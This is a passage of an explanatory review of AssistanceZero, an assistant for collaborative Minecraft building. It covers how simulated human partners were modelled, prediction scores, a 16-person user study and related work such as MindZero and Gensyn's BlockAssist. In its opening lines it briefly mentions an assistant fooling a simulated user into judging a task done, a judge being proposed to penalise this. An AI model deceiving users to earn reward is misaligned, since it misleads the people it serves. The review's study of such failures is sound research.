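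Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest applying their approach to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The judge would give the assistant a low score even if it had fooled the simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained small assistants in a similar way and tested them with 283 people. People preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, no better than chance, when its training partner was a language model merely told to act like a user. They preferred it 58% of the time when the partner had itself trained on real users' messages. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds clarifying questions to the game, with penalties for reading a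 question, answering it and receiving the wrong help.

None of this work addresses the fact that AssistanceZero takes a block grid as input and learns from known plans. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to infer a partner's goal from an image, without giving them the true goal during training. In its construction task, a simulated person on a 10 by 10 grid wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and a helper has to work out which two and then move one of them. The image shows the whole grid from above, with the person's path drawn on it, so it is much easier to interpret than a Minecraft player's view.

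At each step, the model proposes two possible goals and gives each a probability, q. Its reward in training depends on how well these goals explain what the person has done:

reward = Σ q × log P(actions | goal) − Σ q × log q

For each goal the model proposes, a planning program calculates P, the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as the person did. The formula can also account for some goals being more common than others, but the researchers treated all goals in this task as equally likely. Suppose the model proposes two goals, and the person's actions have a probability of 0.03 under one and 0.01 under the other. The reward is highest when the model assigns the goals probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which matches the result of Bayes' rule. Proposing a goal that explains the actions badly lowers the maximum reward, so the model learns to look for better ones.

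After training in simulation, helpers based on two small models made the simulated person 23.0% and 24.5% faster than working alone. With a 24.5% speedup, a task that takes 100 steps alone takes about 80. Before training, the same models gave speedups of 1.4% and −0.1%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their predictions kept changing and the helper kept turning around before it reached an object.

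The comparison with the large models was uneven. Zhang and colleagues told only their own models that the person always picks up the nearer object first, and they tested the large models without extended reasoning to keep them fast enough for live help. In a household task with text descriptions instead of images, Gemini-3-Flash gave a speedup of 17.7%, close to the 19.1% of the best small model. Its failure on the grid may therefore have come more from trouble reading the picture than from trouble inferring goals.

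The construction task is also much smaller than MBAG. There are only 28 possible pairs of objects, so a program could calculate the probability of every one. The simulated person took the shortest path except for random moves 15% of the time, which probably made their behaviour easy for the planning program to explain. The test used 20 layouts, each run three times. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with 12 real people, who worked 19.7% faster with its help, but that test covered only the household task, where the model read text.

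## Predicting real builders and testing the assistant with them

AssistanceZero learned to help by playing thousands of games with a simulated partner, so what it learned about people depended on how well that partner imitated them. If the partner never hesitated or made mistakes, the assistant could learn to misread people who do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built eight models of human players and compared them with recordings of real players. They then had 16 people try an assistant trained with one of these models.

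### Eighteen recordings and eight models

The recordings cover 18 episodes in which five people built houses from the training set. Four of them had played Minecraft before. In nine episodes, the researchers asked the builder to work alone, quickly and efficiently. In the other nine, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The two players could watch each other build but had no other way to communicate.

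Two of the eight models used none of these recordings. They trained alone on houses whose plans they could see, and learned to earn as many points as possible. One trained with AlphaZero, and the other with PPO plus a bonus for varying its actions. This makes the PPO model approximately Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it usually chooses the best action, and the worse an action is, the less often it chooses it. Researchers in this field often assume that people behave this way.

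Three more models used behaviour cloning. One learned from the solo recordings, one from the assisted recordings and one from all 18. All three models had access to the plan, as the people did.

Eighteen episodes is so little data that a neural network could memorise them. To make that harder, the researchers shuffled the block types in the training examples, so that every oak block in both the plan and the world might become glass. A clone trained this way learns to place whatever block the plan requires rather than the oak that people placed in the recordings. The clones also had a memory and received the person's previous action as an input. Memory improved the predictions, even though MBAG's formal definition assumes that a person's choices depend only on the current state and the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory could let one model imitate players of different skill,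 since a player's earlier moves show how good they are.

The last three models use a method called piKL, which adds a search to each of the three clones.

### How well the models predicted people

Laidlaw and colleagues scored the predictions with cross entropy. They took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded action, then averaged the results. For example, if a model gave two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.30, and the cross entropy is 1.50. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every recorded action a probability of 1 would score 0.

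The table shows each model's cross entropy on recordings of people building alone and how much of a house it completed by itself. The cloned and piKL models predicted recordings left out of their training.

| Human model | Cross entropy | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo recordings | 2.11 | 13% | 58% |
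| Cloned, assisted recordings | 2.13 | 18% | 71% |
| Cloned, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo recordings | 2.18 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted recordings | 2.25 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

A model that gave the same probability to each of 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people worse than blind guessing would. It had probably learned to put nearly all its probability on the highest-reward next move, leaving almost none for the many other things people do. Cross entropy heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to an action the person then takes. The best clone's score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action the person took, which is good when thousands of actions are possible.

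The clones were much slower than people, though. After 20 minutes, the best ones had built 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over time, the usual weakness of behaviour cloning.

Predicting people and building like them are partly separate skills. When the researchers removed the person's previous action from the best clone's input, its predictions got worse (cross entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.40), but it still completed 71% of the house in 20 minutes. The previous action probably helps prediction because people often repeat actions, for example by taking several steps in the same direction.

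### Searching without straying far from the clone

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents the approach behind piKL, which was developed to imitate skilled board game players. A clone, meaning a program trained to copy players' moves, tends to play worse than the strong chess players it copies because it doesn't learn the planning behind their moves. A program that only tries to win plays better than people but in a different way. The paper's method searches ahead for good moves while penalising the program for departing from the clone's choices.

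In MBAG, piKL runs a Monte Carlo tree search much like AssistanceZero's, with a constant c in the rule for choosing which action to try next:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a), N and n(a) mean the same as before, but π(a) is now the clone's probability of choosing a, and c determines how closely the search follows the clone. Laidlaw and colleagues set c to 30 for piKL, whereas AssistanceZero uses 1.

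Suppose a player can either place a correct plank or wander off. The clone gives the plank a probability of 30% and wandering 70%, while the search rates the plank at 1, the best possible result, and wandering at 0, the worst. In 100 simulations, the search tries the plank about 94 times with c at 1, about 55 times with c at 10, and about 38 times with c at 30. If the model then acts in proportion to these counts, with c at 30 it places the plank somewhat more often than the clone does, but still wanders off most of the time.

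This resembles solving a problem in which the model tries to maximise

expected reward − λ × distance from the clone

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in piKL, which is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger c means a larger λ and so a stronger penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared three values of c. After five minutes, people had built 42% of a house. With c at 10, the model had built 60% by then, and its cross entropy was 2.28. With c at 50, the cross entropy fell to 1.91, but the model had built only 36%. With c at 30, the cross entropy was 1.98 and the model had built 44%. The researchers picked 30, which came close to people's speed, so the match in the table is partly a result of tuning and is not independent evidence that piKL plans as people do.

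In chess and Go, search made the clones better at predicting people. Jacob and colleagues started with a clone that predicted 53.2% of moves by chess players rated 1900 to 1999, and search raised this to 54.3%. For players rated around 1100, accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%, perhaps because weaker players plan less. In MBAG, search made predictions slightly worse, raising the best clone's cross entropy from 1.89 to 1.98. The chess clones learned from roughly 10 million games for each range of ratings, so MBAG's search started from a much weaker clone.

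The loss was larger when people had a helper. The best clone scored 1.99 on those recordings, and its piKL version 2.20. One likely reason is that piKL plans as though the other player will do nothing. A person who sees the helper starting on the roof may work on something else. The search does not account for this, although the clone may have learned some of this behaviour from the assisted recordings.

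A single value of c also gives every simulated builder the same balance between habit and planning. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used a range of penalty strengths to imitate players of different skill, and trained a partner to play with them. In MBAG, any differences between simulated builders must come from the clone, which was trained on data from only five people.

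### Which partner produced the best assistant

To see how much the choice of partner matters, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models, then tested every assistant with every model for 100 episodes per pair. The table shows some of the results. Both test partners in the table are versions based on all 18 recordings, and "actions" are blocks the partner placed or broke.

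| Partner used to train the assistant | Cloned partner: actions | Cloned partner: house completed | piKL partner: actions | piKL partner: house completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 71% | 250 | 91% |
| PPO | 191 | 71% | 230 | 93% |
| AlphaZero | 192 | 70% | 215 | 90% |
| Cloned, all recordings | 166 | 80% | 204 | 92% |
| piKL, all recordings | 159 | 78% | 183 | 91% |

The assistants trained with PPO and AlphaZero partners were the least helpful. The assistant trained with the PPO partner reduced the piKL partner's actions by 8%, compared with 27% for the assistant trained with the piKL partner. The piKL-trained assistant also reduced the cloned partner's actions by about 20%, roughly as much as the assistant trained with that clone. Differences of less than about ten actions may be due to chance.

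Laidlaw and colleagues take the poor results of the PPO and AlphaZero partners as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. They don't explain in detail how such partners mislead an assistant, but the partners' speed is probably part of the problem. A PPO partner finishes nearly the whole house within five minutes, so an assistant has little time to work out the plan and little left to build afterwards. When the researchers tested the assistants with the PPO partner, all eight increased its work, including the one trained with it, perhaps because they mostly got in the way.

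The assistant may also draw conclusions that hold for a rational partner but not for people, such as taking a delay in removing a block as approval of it. Suppose a block is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a near-rational partner standing beside a wrong block removes it at once 90% of the time. If the partner leaves the block alone, an assistant used to such partners should lower the probability that it is wrong from 50% to about 9%. But if people remove such blocks at once only 10% of the time, the probability should fall only to about 47%.

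Suh and colleagues found a similar pattern with chat assistants. A language model told to role-play a user tends to be too cooperative and predictable as a training partner. Assistants trained this way did much worse when tested with a simulator trained on real users' messages. An assistant trained with that more realistic simulator also worked well with the role-playing ones. Using a larger language model to role-play did not produce a better assistant, but using a larger version of the simulator trained on real messages did.

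All six of MBAG's cloned and piKL models come from the same five people, though. An assistant that works well with several of these models may have learned the habits of those five builders. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared cloned players with real ones in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and found that the clones' movements did not cover everything people did. It concluded that tests with such models can't give a complete comparison of assistants.

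### Sixteen people, four conditions

For their study with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all 18 recordings. Each of the 16 participants received a different house from the test set and built it five times. They first built it alone to practice with the controls and the plan. Then they built it once under each of four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned imitator, and with an experienced human player. Only the participants could see the plan, and none of the assistants had seen the house before.

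People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, which could make the last assistant look better than the first. The researchers therefore balanced the order so each condition came first, second, third and last equally often. They did not tell participants which assistant they had or whether the three assistants differed.

After each session with an assistant, participants rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The intervals in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

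| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned imitator | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero's lead over the imitator is large compared with the uncertainty. Participants said the imitator was no help at all, which matches the simulated tests, where it built about 3% of the house. AssistanceZero's rating was about three fifths of the way from the imitator's to the human expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero in one place as nearly as helpful as the expert, and in another they say a sizeable gap remains. The second description fits the ratings better.

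The researchers also counted how many blocks each participant placed or broke, and divided the count with an assistant by the same person's count when building alone. This adjusts for some houses needing more blocks and some players making more mistakes. The balanced order matters because practice can also change the ratio. Suppose practice alone lowers a person's count from 300 to 270, and the assistant does nothing. Someone who builds alone first gets a ratio of 0.9, which looks like a 10% saving, while someone who builds alone last gets 1.11. Over enough people, the two effects roughly cancel out.

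Participants needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues show the reduction in a chart but don't state its size, so it can't be compared precisely with the 27% from the simulated tests. The reduction was statistically significant in a one-sided t-test (p < 0.05), meaning that if the assistant made no difference, a reduction at least this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

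A one-sided test checks only for a reduction, so it requires less evidence than a two-sided test, which checks for a change in either direction. With 16 participants, the average reduction has to be about 1.75 times its standard error to pass a one-sided test and about 2.13 times to pass a two-sided one. The researchers had good reason to expect a reduction, because the assistant had helped most of its simulated partners. But an assistant that places wrong blocks can also create work, as all eight assistants did for the PPO partner, so a two-sided test would have been more convincing.

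The count leaves out walking, looking around and waiting, so someone who places fewer blocks may not finish sooner, especially if they spend time checking what the assistant has built.

No participant played with an assistant trained with any of the other seven human models. The study therefore supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that real people benefit from the extra work of building a piKL human model. To test that, researchers could give the same participants two AssistanceZero assistants, one trained with a piKL human model and one with a PPO human model.

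### What the assistant did after a correction

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. They commented that after they broke just one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed several more. The recording of the overly tall walls on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page shows the same behavior.

The assistant could learn in training that one broken block is evidence about the rest of its row, without anyone writing a rule for it. The network's settings did not change during the study, so the assistant used the correction through its memory of the current episode, and the correction would not have carried over to a later game.

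Two other recordings show the assistant helping before anyone corrects it. In one, a participant digs the outline of a foundation, and the assistant starts breaking the blocks inside it. In the other, the participant begins a roof and then works on a different part of the house while the assistant continues the roof. The roof is a harder test because the assistant has to infer its shape from the part already built.

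Laidlaw and colleagues describe some of this behaviour as understanding pragmatic communication, but the evidence for that is weaker. A participant who digs an outline may be signalling to the assistant or may just find it easier to start at the edge, and the assistant would respond the same way in either case. The assistant also probably learned little about deliberate signals from its training partner, because piKL's search assumes that the other player will do nothing.

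The recordings show what the assistant can do, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how many corrections it followed or how often it broke blocks that the person wanted to keep. Researchers could measure this by asking participants to break one block of a correct wall, for example to make room for a window. An assistant that understood the correction would leave the other blocks alone, while one that had only learned to copy its partner's breaking would start breaking the rest of the wall.

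### How far the study reaches

The study had only 16 participants, enough to detect large differences but too few to show much about who benefits. An expert who already builds efficiently may gain less than a beginner, or may give the assistant clearer evidence. Only one person built each house, so it is also hard to tell whether a poor result came from the builder or the plan.

Participants built assigned designs, which makes the results less informative about ordinary building. They had already built the house at least once before working with an assistant, and they had the finished design in front of them. Someone designing their own house might add a window, dislike it and remove it. AssistanceZero learned to treat broken blocks as errors in carrying out a fixed plan, so it could misread someone who is still deciding what they want.

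The houses were also small, and most people could nearly finish one in 20 minutes. The assistant might do better with a castle, because it could learn the design of one tower and use it for the next three. But it could also repeat a wrong guess across much more of the building before the builder noticed.

Participants and assistants couldn't exchange messages, so a builder who wanted a stone roof had to start building it and hope the assistant would notice.

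AssistanceZero read the block grid, while the human expert had to look around on an ordinary screen. The expert received a higher rating despite having less information. Because AssistanceZero used the grid, the study provides no evidence about how well its approach would work from pixels, where the assistant would first have to detect which block the person had broken.

Laidlaw and colleagues address some of these issues. They balanced the order of the conditions, used houses that were new to the assistants, and gave confidence intervals for the ratings. They also explain why they shrank the houses and wrote their own simulator. But their paper has no section on limitations, and it doesn't discuss how the small houses, the assigned plans or the block grid might affect the results. They propose assistance games in which chat messages count as actions, but for language models rather than the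 Minecraft assistant.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) describes a study without two of these restrictions. Its 45 participants played a cooking game called CookSim in their web browsers, with assistants that saw images of the kitchen from above and from a first-person view. Participants and assistants could exchange text messages during play. Before starting, participants also stated how fast they wanted the assistant to work and how often it could interrupt them, and the researchers gave it these preferences. The project's simulated users vary in the same two preferences, so the researchers could check whether simulated and real users behave alike. The recipes were still assigned.

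### BlockAssist

According to Gensyn, its public assistant BlockAssist started with only the game's basic commands and learned the rest from its users. Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)* says that users played a guided scenario in which they had to build a given structure. After each session, the user's own computer retrained the model. Users then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Gensyn's test network recorded the submission.

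Unlike the fixed network in the study, BlockAssist could in principle adapt to one person's habits. But a single session provides very little data compared with the recordings and thousands of simulated episodes used to develop AssistanceZero. Because BlockAssist gave its users a structure to build, it also didn't test whether the method works when people choose their own designs.

Gensyn claimed that this kind of learning scales better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the software collects the data while people play and nobody has to label it. Neither the announcement nor the company's documentation gives measurements to support the claim, and no independent test of the assistant seems to exist. The submissions recorded on the network show that people took part, but not that their assistants were useful. PixelTamer, in *Gensyn BlockAssist*, describes one uploaded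 model in a single line, with no performance figures.

The package containing the code was last released on 27 October 2025, according to PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software, and Gensyn has since stopped maintaining BlockAssist. The company also applied the idea to programming in CodeAssist, which, according to Gensyn's documentation, learns from whether users keep, edit or delete the code it writes. Much of that evidence is a reaction to the assistant's own output, like a Minecraft player breaking a misplaced block. It includes less of what AssistanceZero mostly relied on, a person's own progress towards a goal.
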